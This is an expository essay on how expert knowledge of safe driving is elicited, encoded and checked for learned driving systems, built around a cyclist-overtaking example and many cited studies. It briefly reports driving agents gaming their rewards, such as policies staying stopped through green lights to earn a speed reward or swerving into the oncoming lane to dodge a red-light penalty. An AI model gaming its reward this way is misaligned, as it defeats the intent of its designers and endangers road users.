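# Expert knowledge of safe driving in learned driving systems: how it is gathered, encoded and checked

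## What is passed from expert drivers to a learning system

A learned driving system controls a vehicle with a function fitted to recorded drives, simulated driving, or both. Earlier self-driving software relied mostly on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Learning has replaced much of that work, but it does not determine what counts as good driving, so developers turn to driving instructors, examiners, professional drivers, lawyers and traffic-safety researchers. Their knowledge comes as advice, statutes, habits and opinions about particular drives, and someone has to convert it into the numbers and examples that a training algorithm uses.

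A car in Britain comes up behind a cyclist on a road whose centre line is solid on the car's side. The car can squeeze past inside its lane, cross the line to leave more room, or wait. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the car 1.8 metres, and the rider's outer elbow 1 metre from the kerb, squeezing past leaves at most 0.7 metres. Under *The Highway Code*, the official guide for British road users, drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, which would put this car 0.8 metres over the line. Rule 129, as worded in the bulletin *Lines and lane markings on the road*, forbids crossing such a line, except that a driver may cross if necessary, on a clear road, to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. Under *Highway Code Rule 163*, the driver should wait if the clearance is impossible or the pass unsafe. The car may therefore be free to cross the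 line to pass a rider at 9 mph, but it has to stay behind one at 12 mph, which takes nearly a minute longer over 500 metres than driving at 30 mph.

### Policy, trajectory, reward and return

The policy is the learned function that chooses the vehicle's next action from what it perceives. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Ten times per simulated second, such a policy takes in the nearest 63 objects and 200 pieces of road, along with the car's speed and route, and chooses one of seven accelerations and one of thirteen steering angles. Behind the cyclist, one such action would be to brake gently and keep the wheel straight. A trajectory is a vehicle's path over time through one traffic situation, here the approach, the wait and the pass.

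The reward function is a formula that scores behaviour during training by adding up reward terms. In the Tartu simulator, reaching a waypoint on the route adds 0.25 to the score. Hitting another vehicle subtracts C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. With C at 1, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 2, which cancels the reward from eight waypoints. A crash also ends the drive, so the agent (the program that acts and learns) can't collect any further reward.

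Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Waiting behind a cyclist brings little immediate reward but protects later rewards. Squeezing past reaches waypoints sooner but, very rarely, causes a crash. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected return, an average over all the trajectories it might produce. A rare crash therefore counts only as much as its probability times its penalty, and if the developer sets that penalty too low, the car will learn to squeeze past.

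### Learning from drives and learning from scores

In imitation learning, a developer records human drives and trains the policy to act much as the driver did at each recorded moment. If the drivers waited behind cyclists, the policy will tend to wait too, and nobody has to write a reward function. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different actions, normally in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to higher returns more probable. Because it has no demonstrations to copy, it may pass cyclists badly thousands of times before it learns to pass them well.

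According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, is still the main way to train systems that go straight from sensor data to a planned path. But recordings cover a narrow range of situations. A cloned policy that drifts half a metre too close to the rider may reach a position the recorded drivers were never in. It then has no example of how to recover, and its errors add up. Rowe and colleagues say that more recordings alone do not fix this. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats imitation as a "policy bootstrapper" that supplies a good prior for normal driving, and reinforcement learning as the stage that refines the policy towards safety margins, comfort and compliance with the law.

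### Why developers add expert knowledge

Rowe and colleagues call safety-critical interactions "vanishingly rare in human driving logs", and Xu and colleagues partly attribute the fragility of imitation-trained policies in dangerous conditions to this gap. Developers cannot fill it by deliberately causing crashes. An examiner can describe a bad pass in one sentence, while a test fleet might drive for a long time before recording one.

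A penalty for collisions alone gives a learning agent little information, even if a simulator lets it crash millions of times. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) discusses the simplest version, a fixed negative number if there is a collision and zero otherwise. Passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare then scores the same as passing with 1.5 metres, and the agent can learn that close passes are dangerous only by hitting someone. The review recommends adding a term that reacts to risk before contact, for instance one based on time-to-collision, the seconds left until impact if both road users continue as they are. The penalty starts when this time falls below a threshold, which someone who knows traffic has to supply, and it can grow as the time shrinks.

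Besides being slow, learning can stop early at a mediocre policy. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a highway scene in which two slow vehicles box in the agent's car. A safe way out is to slow down, drop back and use the gap behind, but the intermediate steps can lower the reward before anything improves. With their discount factor of 0.8, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a tenth of an immediate one, which makes the manoeuvre look even worse. An agent that explores on its own may therefore settle for following the slow vehicles. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple lane-change controller, kept the agent's policy close to the controller's choices early in training, and added the controller's drives to the agent's practice data. They report that the agent drove better as a result, although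 the controller was far from optimal.

Some traffic rules are conventions, and penalizing collisions is a poor way to teach them. Sisask and colleagues trained their policies through self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving vehicles, and gave no reward for yielding at the line where a side road meets a main road. They then staged 63 encounters at such lines. There were no crashes, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. Hiding the lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter. The agents had learned to take turns, but not in the order the traffic code requires. The cyclist's road poses the same problem, because a collision penalty doesn't distinguish a solid line from bare asphalt.

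### The case against writing it down

Rules that people write for driving also pass on the limits of those people. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, studied a popular reward function for the CARLA driving simulator that scores the agent at every step on how well it matches a speed, position and orientation computed from hand-written rules. The agent gets no extra reward for driving better than those rules, and it can exploit them. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the speed reward. CARLA's lights are often red for long periods and green for short ones, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red.

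Their replacement rewards only the share of the route completed. A collision ends the drive, and lesser infractions such as speeding scale down the reward. When each training update used 256 samples, the older reward did better, with a driving score (route completion, marked down for infractions) of 34 against 21. At 1,024 samples, the older reward's score fell to 2 while the simple reward's rose to 38, and training on 300 million samples later brought the simple reward's score to 64. A rule-based planner still scored 73 on the same benchmark, though it received information about the staged hazards that no existing perception system supplies. The hand-written hints in the older reward thus helped with small updates but hindered learning with the large ones that training at scale requires. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) offers some support for this. Its self-play policies had different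 collision rates in traffic made up of self-play agents and in traffic that followed a fixed driver model, and the difference was larger when the reward included terms for comfort and lane alignment.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any human driving data. It outscored specialised systems on three benchmarks. The reward function, which the researchers call minimalistic, still contains terms that people chose, including ones for red lights, stop signs, lane position and harsh acceleration. When Sisask and colleagues used a similar method with a network about a tenth of the size, their policies scored about 30 on CARLA test routes where the original had scored 93. One policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to get round a red light, because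 the line that triggered the penalty covered only its own lane.

Recordings of human driving can replace some of the hand-written reward terms. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The resulting policy caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of tests among replayed human traffic. Using thirty minutes of human driving to pull the policy towards human-like actions cut collisions to 0.7 per cent but raised off-road events from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. The experiment is weak evidence about live encounters because replayed traffic cannot react to the agent. It does weaken the complaint that sparse rewards teach too slowly, since the 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

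I would not read these results as a case for dispensing with experts.

All of them need human choices about what to reward, and the dispute is more about the kind of knowledge than the amount. Li and colleagues repeat an older maxim for reward design: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Hitting the cyclist is an outcome, and so is breaking Rule 129. "Stay in the middle of the lane" is an instruction about how to drive, and an agent rewarded heavily enough for following it will never move out for a cyclist. The 1.5-metre clearance falls somewhere in between. It is official advice, but it is also a rule of thumb that usually leads to safe driving without being the goal itself.

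### Four forms of encoded knowledge

A developer can encode an instructor's rule, such as "Don't pass a cyclist unless you can give them room," as a hard constraint, a reward term, a label or preference, or a demonstration. The choice affects what the agent can later do with the rule.

A hard constraint prevents the car from taking certain actions. In a typical design, the policy proposes an action and a separate program predicts the resulting trajectory. If that trajectory breaks the rule, the program substitutes a permitted action such as braking. Developers can run this filter during training, on the finished vehicle, or both. It makes driving more conservative, as Li and colleagues note. A filter that contains only "never cross a solid line" would keep the car behind a rider at 6 mph until the line ends, although Rule 129 may allow the pass. Constrained reinforcement learning is less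 strict because it limits the expected total penalty for violations over a whole drive, so an individual bad pass can still occur.

A reward term penalises a close pass but does not forbid it. The term applies at each simulator step during reinforcement learning and is normally not used once the car is on the road. Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms in use into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Developers commonly add these terms up with weights, so enough progress can outweigh the penalty for a close pass. Some terms reward behaviour only because developers hope it will lead to good outcomes. This is called reward shaping, and it speeds up learning but can also distort it.

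Experts can also judge drives instead of formulating rules. A label records a verdict on one drive, such as "unsafe pass". A pairwise preference records which of two trajectories is better, for example waiting rather than squeezing through a gap. Experts usually make these judgements before reinforcement learning begins. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that predicts the judgements, and uses its output as the reward. Labels can also support imitation by marking which recordings deserve copying. Xu and colleagues advise reserving costly manual annotation for rare or safety-critical scenes and automating the rest. Li and colleagues describe one system, Gen-Drive, in which a model trained on images and text helped produce the preferences, so it is unclear how much human expertise the reward model still reflects.

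A demonstration is a recorded human drive. It is usually used first for imitation, but it can also shape later training. Cornelisse and colleagues fitted a small imitation model to their half hour of driving, froze it, and then penalised the policy throughout reinforcement learning for straying from that model's action probabilities. Another method, dataset aggregation, consults the expert repeatedly. The learner drives, and the expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches, including some that no good driver would get into. A demonstration does not record why the driver acted. Ten recordings of cars waiting behind a cyclist do not show whether the drivers waited because of the line, the clearance or a bend ahead.

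### From the expert to the tested agent

The instructor's sentence must go through several steps before a car can act on it. A developer first chooses the experts and questions them by a planned procedure, called elicitation. A lawyer will probably bring up the 10 mph exception, while an instructor may talk about how riders wobble on a climb. Experts also use tacit knowledge, which they act on but cannot state, so the developer has to study how they drive and make judgments as well as what they say.

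To turn the experts' answers into a formula, the developer has to settle details they left open, such as whether the 1.5 metres start at the car's mirror or its door. The developer then has to weigh clearance against other goals, such as staying within the lane line and making progress. Experts will disagree about some passes, so the developer has to find out how much they disagree and then either merge their judgements or keep them separate. Before training, the team can try the rules and the reward function on drives whose quality it already knows. After training, the team runs a closed-loop test, in which the agent's actions change what happens next, so that a simulated cyclist can swerve when the car comes too close.

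## Choosing experts and questioning them

Researchers have questioned driving instructors, examiners, racing drivers, vehicle engineers and academics to gather expert knowledge for automated vehicles. These groups know different things. An instructor sees beginners make mistakes every working day, while a safety researcher may know the crash statistics without being a better driver than average. A developer therefore has to decide what kind of expertise they need before choosing whom to invite.

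### Who counts as an expert

In *Driving Instructors are Not Much Better*, Austers, Reņģe and Šķilters (2015) say a person can be called an expert either for having superior knowledge or skill or because other people go to that person for advice. Learners go to driving instructors for advice, but it is less certain that instructors have superior knowledge. In Latvia, where the study took place, anyone who had held a licence for three years could become an instructor after a two-month course.

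Austers and colleagues asked 32 instructors, 78 drivers classed as non-violators and 74 drivers with eight penalty points to rank ten traffic violations by how much each contributes to accidents. The groups' average ranks did not differ significantly on seven of the ten. Instructors ranked speeding higher than the penalised drivers did (average rank 1.8 against 3.1) and ranked reversing and U-turn offences lower. The instructors' rankings did not differ significantly from the non-violators' on any violation. In a second study, 32 instructors and 216 ordinary drivers rated seven unwritten rules of Latvian traffic, and the two groups agreed on how much those rules help safety.

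The researchers conclude that instructors are only slightly better than ordinary drivers at judging which violations lead to accidents. The rankings show only that the groups think alike. Finding out which group is more accurate would require comparing each group's ranking with accident counts. Still, a developer who hires instructors to correct the public's beliefs about risk may find that the instructors hold the same beliefs.

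Years of driving experience are no better as a criterion. Austers and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Duncan, Williams and Brown that compared trained experts, experienced ordinary drivers and novices. The experienced drivers did fairly badly at checking mirrors, braking into intersections and keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The novices were closer to the trained experts on these skills than the experienced drivers were.

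Racing drivers are undisputedly skilled, but at a different task from driving safely on public roads. For *What makes a good driver on public roads and race tracks?*, Doubek, Salzmann and de Winter (2021) interviewed ten driving instructors, ten Porsche engineers and ten Porsche race drivers for about an hour each. Doubek worked at Porsche, and the company's motorsport department recruited the race drivers. Participants described good driving from the point of view of a driver, then an instructor, a passenger and finally a pedestrian watching a car go by. They also commented on ten video clips from towns, country roads and race tracks. The researchers sorted the answers under four headings: individual factors (such as stress), perception, planning, and stabilisation (carrying out the plan with the wheel and pedals). They counted each theme once per person, however often that person mentioned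 it.

The interviewees said that a good driver reaches the limit of what the vehicle can do on the track but stays away from it on the road. In both places, they described a good driver as self-confident, unstressed and not aggressive, and they considered posture and where the driver looks very important. A programmer could turn the remark about limits into a cap on sideways acceleration, but someone would have to supply the number. Because a learned policy has no posture, the remarks on posture are more useful for software that monitors a human driver, an application in which Doubek and colleagues see potential.

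The evidence here on whether highly skilled drivers crash less is thin, but it suggests that greater skill can come with less safe driving. Doubek and colleagues say that fast driving is the opposite of safe driving, citing among others a 1974 study by Williams and O'Neill, but they make the point in passing and give no crash figures. They also describe interviews with new drivers by Day and colleagues (2018). The drivers' control of the car became smoother within three months of getting a licence, but as they gained experience and handling skill, they began to drive more aggressively and test the car's limits, especially when with people their own age.

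Even with good data, crash records would be an unreliable way to pick experts. McKnight and Adams (1970), in *Driver Education Task Analysis*, rejected them as a measure of driving courses because accidents also depend on road conditions, how much a person drives and local policing, and because personality and age affect behaviour along with training. The objection is probably stronger for individuals, since most people have so few crashes that luck explains much of the difference between them.

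A developer can instead test the candidates. Grahn, Kujala and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Drivers' Prospective Thinking-Aloud to Enhance Automated Driving Technologies*, gave Finnish driving instructors a hazard prediction test before selecting some of them for a study on public roads. In such tests, people usually watch a traffic film that stops just before a hazard develops, then say what will happen next. Unlike a job title, the result is direct evidence of the ability the researchers wanted to study, but it covers only that ability. It doesn't show, for example, whether an instructor knows when the law lets a driver cross a solid line.

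### Task analysis

Task analysis breaks an activity down into the situations a person faces and the behaviour each one calls for. McKnight and Adams carried out the largest early task analysis of driving at the Human Resources Research Organization, under a contract from the US road safety agency. American high schools were teaching nearly two million students a year to drive, and evaluators could not say whether the courses worked because nobody had written down what good driving consists of.

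McKnight and Adams considered watching drivers but decided against it. Observers would spend most of their time on routine behaviour and might never see behaviour that was rare but critical. The driving they saw might be bad, and they could not see what drivers perceived or thought. Half a century later, developers who train policies on recorded drives face much the same difficulties.

The team started instead from the road system. They listed over 1,000 characteristics that a driver may have to respond to, such as curves, snow, traffic signals, cars ahead and the driver's own fatigue. They then asked what each one requires of the driver, alone and in combination with up to three others. A snow-covered hill, for example, requires behaviours that neither a hill nor snow requires alone. The team drew on nearly 600 textbooks, research reports, laws and films, and identified about 1,500 behaviours.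 They grouped these into tasks such as passing or parking, and noted the cues for when to begin or stop.

In the cyclist's case, an analyst would list a slow rider, a solid line, a climb and an oncoming car, each with its own rule. But the analyst has to consider them together to see that the driver must drop back early, because the rider may wobble on the climb and the oncoming car has no room to move aside.

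This method is less complete than it seems, although completeness is its attraction. A thousand characteristics give almost half a million pairs and more than 41 billion sets of four. No team can examine them all, so analysts have to choose the combinations that seem to matter, and the result doesn't show which ones they didn't think of.

Accident data could not show which of the 1,500 behaviours mattered most, so McKnight and Adams asked driver educators, police officers, licensing officials and fleet safety staff. Each evaluator was to rank the behaviours within three groups of 25 by how critical they were, so that every behaviour would receive five rankings. That plan implies about 100 evaluators. Seven did not return complete forms, which left some behaviours with four rankings. The researchers converted the ranks to scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, then averaged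 the scores for each behaviour. They report high agreement.

A programmer could use the list to check that the simulator contains the situation for each behaviour and that some rule or reward term applies to it. The criticality scores can help the programmer decide what to build first, but they would make poor penalty weights because they only show how a behaviour ranks within its group. The lowest-ranked behaviour would get a negative score even if every behaviour in the group were a matter of life and death. McKnight and Adams were also describing the minimum that a new driver should be able to do, which is a low standard for a commercial vehicle.

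### Retelling one difficult incident

A task analysis covers the whole of driving but gives little detail on how a good driver reads a particular moment. The critical decision interview examines one such moment in depth. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s, largely through work with fire commanders. Austers and colleagues draw on Klein's account of fast decisions, in which people assess the situation from experience and mentally run through a possible action, rather than listing and comparing options. If asked for general rules, people who decide this way may give rules that play no part in their decisions.

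The interviewer therefore asks for one real incident that tested the expert's skill, and goes through it several times. An instructor might choose a learner's attempt to pass a cyclist just before a bend. On the first pass, the instructor tells the story without interruption. On the second, they put the events on a timeline together and mark the points at which the instructor could have acted differently. On the third, the interviewer asks what the instructor saw, expected to happen next, and was trying to do at each point. On the last, the interviewer changes the facts, asking whether the instructor would have braked if the rider had been going faster or the road had been straight, and also asks what a beginner would have missed.

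The questioning produces a short series of decisions, with the cues behind each one. From the cues, a programmer can work out what the car has to perceive. If the instructor braked because the rider looked over a shoulder, a system that represents cyclists as moving boxes cannot learn the same response. The altered versions of the story help show where a rule stops applying, and each can become a test scenario.

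The method's main weakness is its reliance on memory. An expert who knows how an incident ended may recall warning signs that they did not notice at the time. People also choose incidents because they are memorable, so ten interviews may yield ten unusual events and nothing about ordinary days. The driving studies in this section used other methods, and the case for using this one with drivers rests mostly on its record in other occupations.

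### Thinking aloud at the wheel

An expert who talks while driving does not have to recall the drive afterwards. The researcher needs a route, a recorder and some practice time, and gets a transcript they can match with video of the road.

In the Finnish study, the instructors selected with the hazard test drove in real traffic and said aloud what they expected to happen. A remark such as "that rider is going to pull out round the parked van" gives a programmer a prediction and its cause, whereas a comment on the driver's own actions, such as "I'm slowing down", adds little to the speed record. Grahn and colleagues collected the sources of uncertainty that instructors reported in particular places and how the instructors adapted to them. They suggest using this material to recognise situations in which an automated car should hand control back to a person. It could also provide labels for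 a model that predicts what other road users will do.

*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) studied eight assessors who train new examiners at the Dutch driving test organisation. An automated lane keeping system drives by itself in motorway traffic but can ask the human to take over. The researchers had a professional driver imitate one in a Renault Espace, at up to 60 km/h in real traffic jams. Each assessor sat in the back, behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel that copied the movements of the real one, and watched the road on a screen. A researcher beside the assessor triggered the takeover requests and reminded the assessor to keep talking.

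The main part of the drive lasted 73 minutes on average. The assessors received 88 requests to take over and took control another 43 times without one. The system allowed them to look away from the road, but they mostly kept watching it. When they received a request, they immediately checked all around the car, and they wanted to know the reason for the request. Several took over because the car had left a large gap or was holding up traffic. One explained that other drivers would not understand why the car was going so slowly.

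Those unprompted takeovers are the most useful result for somebody writing a reward function. A simple term for following distance penalises gaps that are too short, but these experts also objected to gaps that were too long, so the term may need an upper limit. The study does not give a value for that limit. Its five-second threshold for an urgent request came from the researchers' set-up, not from the assessors.

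The set-up influenced what the assessors talked about. Four researchers took turns running the sessions; one issued non-urgent requests relatively often, while two others more often let a situation such as a growing gap escalate, which led to many voluntary takeovers. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge that talking may also have made the assessors more analytical than usual. One assessor attributed his constant alertness to his profession, and another thought that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less. These assessors are suitable if the aim is to describe what an examiner would want to see, but a developer who needs to predict how customers will behave would need to ask different people.

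Thinking aloud also misses tacit knowledge, and an expert in a tight spot may simply stop talking.

### Expert surveys

A survey puts the same questions to many people and returns counts, ranks or ratings. It is cheap and can reach experts in countries an interviewer would not visit, but respondents can answer only the questions its designers thought to ask.

In *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) call a car socially compliant if it behaves predictably and meets the expectations of the people around it, including informal local ones, when road users have to work out among themselves who goes first. To build a conceptual framework for developing such cars, they searched the literature, starting with 1,553 records, and discussed the results with experts in an informal interview. They then asked researchers, technicians, policymakers and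 other professionals around the world about the framework in an online survey, and report that the answers affirmed its importance.

That is useful for setting a research agenda. It is weaker as evidence that the framework is right, since people who work on a problem will readily agree that its parts matter. Even if experts agree that a car should respect local norms, a programmer still doesn't know how long it should wait at a roundabout in Delft. Dong and colleagues also list the situations in which they expect social compliance to matter: junctions without signals, roundabouts, merging, and turns across oncoming traffic. This list is more practical because a test team can build those situations.

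Survey answers can be easier to turn into code if the survey asks for quantities. An organiser could show instructors short clips of cars passing a cyclist at 30 mph with different clearances, and ask which passes they would fail in a driving test. The answers would give a range of clearances and show how far the instructors differ. Organisers can also repeat a survey after showing experts each other's answers, as in the Delphi method, though this is more a way of merging judgements than of collecting them.

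### From a transcript to a principle

Interviews and think-aloud sessions produce pages of material that someone has to condense. The most instructive study, *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2026), is also the closest to the example of the cyclist on the road with the solid line. The researchers recruited through their own networks, publication records and referrals. They approached 35 people and interviewed 18, all specialists in automated vehicles from universities and industry. The group included researchers in ethics, law, motion planning and human behaviour, but the published list of participants has no driving instructors or examiners.

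The experts first said what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and then watched a video. An earlier version of the article, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), gives the description that accompanied the video. In it, an automated car is taking its passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The car is not allowed to cross the double yellow lines, and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

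To analyse the answers to the general questions, the researchers split the transcripts into separate statements. For each statement, they recorded the behaviour the expert recommended, the reason for it, and the people whose interests or expectations lay behind the reason. In their example, the behaviour is slowing down near pedestrians, and the reason is the safety of vulnerable road users. They then coded each reason as moral, strategic (about the trip as a whole), tactical (about a manoeuvre among other road users) or operational (about moment-to-moment control), and grouped similar reasons into 13 categories: rule compliance, social appropriateness, environmental impact, fairness, efficiency, acceptance, cultural adaptation, safety, interaction management, comfort, continuous control, control transition, and vigilance and readiness.

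The analysts made choices at each of these steps that affected the results. When an expert gave no reason, the analysts inferred one from the context, so some of the "expert reasons" are their interpretation of what an expert probably meant. One author drew up the list of reasons before others coded it, so the coders could disagree about an item's label but did not independently decide which items to include.

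The coders disagreed about the labels too. Suryana and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa reached 0.77 for the moral label, but was between 0.11 and 0.22 for the strategic label and between 0.00 and 0.18 for the operational one, so the coders agreed on operational reasons little or no more than expected by chance. They settled every difference by discussion to produce a single table, but another team could reasonably have settled on a different one.

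The 13 categories also differ in how many experts support them. Safety draws on many, but five categories rest on one expert each: environmental impact, continuous control, control transition, vigilance and readiness, and acceptance. The expert behind acceptance is numbered 6 in the article's text but 5 in its summary table. Suryana and colleagues note that no new category appeared after the fourteenth interview. This is some evidence that the categories cover the views of experts like those interviewed, but four more interviews with driving examiners might have added others.

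What the experts said about the cyclist became a principle through a further series of inferences. Experts 5, 11 and 17 remarked that a cyclist may feel uncomfortable or stressed when a car follows too closely without overtaking. The researchers discuss this under interaction management and comfort, although they had earlier defined comfort as a matter for the people inside the vehicle. Since overtaking would mean crossing the double line, they read such answers as placing the cyclist's comfort above strict obedience to the rule. The finished principle has three parts:

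1. The safety of the most vulnerable road users always comes first.
2. The car obeys the law by default, but carefully limited deviations may be justified if obedience would endanger vulnerable users or cause discomfort, confusion or indirect risks to the public, provided that the car can fully maintain safety.
3. Any deviation must serve the public good and not merely the convenience of the people in the car.

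A different analyst could take the remark about the stressed cyclist as advice to drop back. If the cyclist is stressed because the car follows too closely, a longer gap solves the problem without breaking any law. The transcript supports both rules, and a learning agent would behave quite differently under each.

The composition of the panel mattered as well. The interviewer asked what the road users in the video would do next, and only some experts went on to say what the car should do. The article cites six who favoured overtaking. Only expert 12, the one participant with a background in the law of automated vehicles, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. A panel of six lawyers and one engineer might have made the second part of the principle stricter.

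The same person may also answer differently when shown a concrete case. Asked in general terms, expert 11 said that a car should follow traffic rules even when moral guidance is unclear. After watching the video, he or she was among those who wanted the car to overtake. Expert 13 cited the 10 mph exception in British law. But the cyclist in the scenario moves at half the car's speed, so the exception could apply only if the car was doing less than 20 mph. A programmer who turned the remark into a rule without including the speeds would get the law wrong.

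Suryana and colleagues also asked experts to rank three parties explicitly. Of the 17 who did, 12 put the cyclist first and nobody put the passenger first. The remaining expert refused, saying that legal and safety obligations should decide. In the question, the cyclist wanted a safe buffer and the passenger only wanted to reach the office on time, so developers can't use the ranking to decide what a car should do when a swerve that protects the cyclist puts the passenger in danger.

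This gives a programmer an order of priority but no quantities. Every overtaking manoeuvre carries some risk, so "fully maintain safety" needs a threshold before a computer can check it. In the British example, the principle might let a car pass the rider doing 12 mph even though Rule 129 forbids it, and a developer would need to consult a lawyer before building that in. Suryana and colleagues say that nobody has yet put this order of priority into a working trajectory planner or tested it there.

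### When a language model does the coding

Bazilinskyy and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to condense their transcripts. They transcribed the recordings with speech-recognition software, corrected the text by hand and removed names. They then asked the model for a thematic analysis of "human requirements during transitions of control", with quotations from a range of participants. The model returned five themes and translated the Dutch quotations into English. A member of the team checked the quotations against the recordings.

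That check catches invented quotations, but it cannot show whether the themes are a fair summary. The wording of the request visibly influenced them, and four of the five titles begin with "Requirement for". One assessor said that he did not know why the system wanted him to take over. Remarks like that became a "Requirement for Causal Understanding", although being puzzled is not the same as requiring an explanation. The instruction to quote a range of participants may also make a theme look more widely shared than it was.

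To test robustness, Bazilinskyy and colleagues gave the same prompt to three other models, which returned between four and eight themes with much the same content. They conclude that the themes are probably not a quirk of one model. This is fair, but the models all had the same prompt, so any slant in it would have affected them all. The lists also varied in detail. The longest, from ChatGPT, had a separate theme for early warnings about motorcycles, emergency lanes and tunnels, which is missing from the published five even though an engineer could start work on it immediately.

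Nobody coded the same transcripts by hand, and the researchers leave that comparison for future work. They cite earlier studies in which language models produced themes similar to those of human coders but could miss themes that depended on context. Human coders are not a perfect standard either, since those in the 18 interviews agreed little on some labels. Whoever does the coding, a developer can link each rule to the statements behind it, mark the reasons that an analyst or a model inferred, and ask the expert to confirm them. In the cyclist's case, the developer would only need to ask whether the expert meant that the car should overtake or drop back.

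## Knowledge that drivers use but cannot state

A follow-up question helps only if the expert knows the answer. A learner thinks about the mirror, the signal and the wheel one after the other. After some years of practice, a driver handles them together while chatting to a passenger, and can report little of what controls these actions. Drivers who are asked about them will usually still give an answer, but they put it together from what an instructor once taught, what seems reasonable, and what kind of driver they would like to be, so it can be wrong even when it is sincere.

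### Stated and measured driving

Roman Mars, who presents the podcast 99% Invisible, illustrated the problem by asking listeners to hold an imaginary steering wheel and mime a lane change to the right. Citing the driving researcher Steve Cloete, he said that most people turn the wheel about 45 degrees to the right and bring it back to the centre. Cloete explained that this is how a driver turns a corner. To change lanes, the driver also has to turn the wheel about as far to the left before straightening it, or the car keeps heading diagonally across the road. At 45 km/h, a car pointing only five degrees off the direction of the road moves sideways by the width of a 3.5-metre lane in a little over three seconds.

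People may just be bad at mime, so the experiments behind the exercise are stronger evidence. *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control* (Xu, 2016) describes a 2002 experiment in which Wallis and colleagues had drivers change lanes in a simulator and took away their view of the road. The drivers steered towards the new lane but left out the return movement, so the simulated car ran off the road on that side. Drivers who were told the outcome after each attempt learned to change lanes correctly within several trials. In a later experiment, drivers had to swerve round an obstacle and come back, which takes three steering movements. Without vision, they made only two. Cloete and Wallis concluded that drivers treat the wheel as if it moved the car sideways without changing its heading.

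Earlier researchers covered drivers' eyes for one to three seconds and found no such failure. Xu points out that those drivers could see again immediately afterwards and learn from what they saw, and that two seconds is too short for a complete lane change.

Xu chose people who had made the error in the simulator and found that they did not make it in a real car. They steered a Toyota Camry while wearing glasses with shutters that could block their view, and an experienced driver worked the pedals and held the speed at about 45 km/h. Each participant made ten lane changes with sight and ten without, and got no feedback on the blind ones. They completed the blind lane changes accurately, but made the old error again when they returned to the simulator. Xu concludes that the forces a driver feels in a moving car are a normal part of steering.

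These drivers knew how to change lanes, but they could use that knowledge only when they could see the road or feel the car move. An engineer who asked them for the steering sequence would probably have got the wrong one. That mistake would do little damage in reinforcement learning, since the agent finds its own steering angles. The finding has more practical relevance to recording demonstrations, because drivers in a stationary simulator lack some of the information they use to steer. The loss may matter most in manoeuvres that depend on feel, such as braking on a slippery road.

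Following distance is a more serious case because developers do write it down. *Minimum and comfortable driving headways* (2001) reports a study in which people followed another car on real roads at 50 to 100 km/h, first at the minimum distance they thought safe and then at a comfortable one. Under both instructions, the drivers fell further back as the speed rose, keeping the gap in seconds constant. When asked how large the gap was, they were much more accurate in metres and car lengths than in seconds, where their estimates were far too high.

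Many of the gaps were also unsafe, given how long the drivers took to react. The researchers found no significant relationship between a driver's minimum gap and how quickly the driver could brake when fully prepared.

Suppose an instructor states a gap of two seconds, but recordings of the instructor's driving show 1.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, those gaps are 28 and 17 metres. A reward term based on the stated gap would penalise the instructor's own driving, and if the developer also trained the policy to imitate the recordings, the two training signals would conflict. The recorded gap is not necessarily the right one, since the instructor may have stated a sound rule and failed to follow it. The developer needs both figures and has to decide whether the car should follow the stated rule or the instructor's actual driving.

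In *Learning headway estimation in driving*, Maimon asked drivers to produce a required gap of one or two seconds in real traffic at 50, 80 and 100 km/h. The task was used to compare training based on seconds with training based on metres and car lengths, with 18 people in each group. The same task would serve to test experts before anyone copies their figures into a formula.

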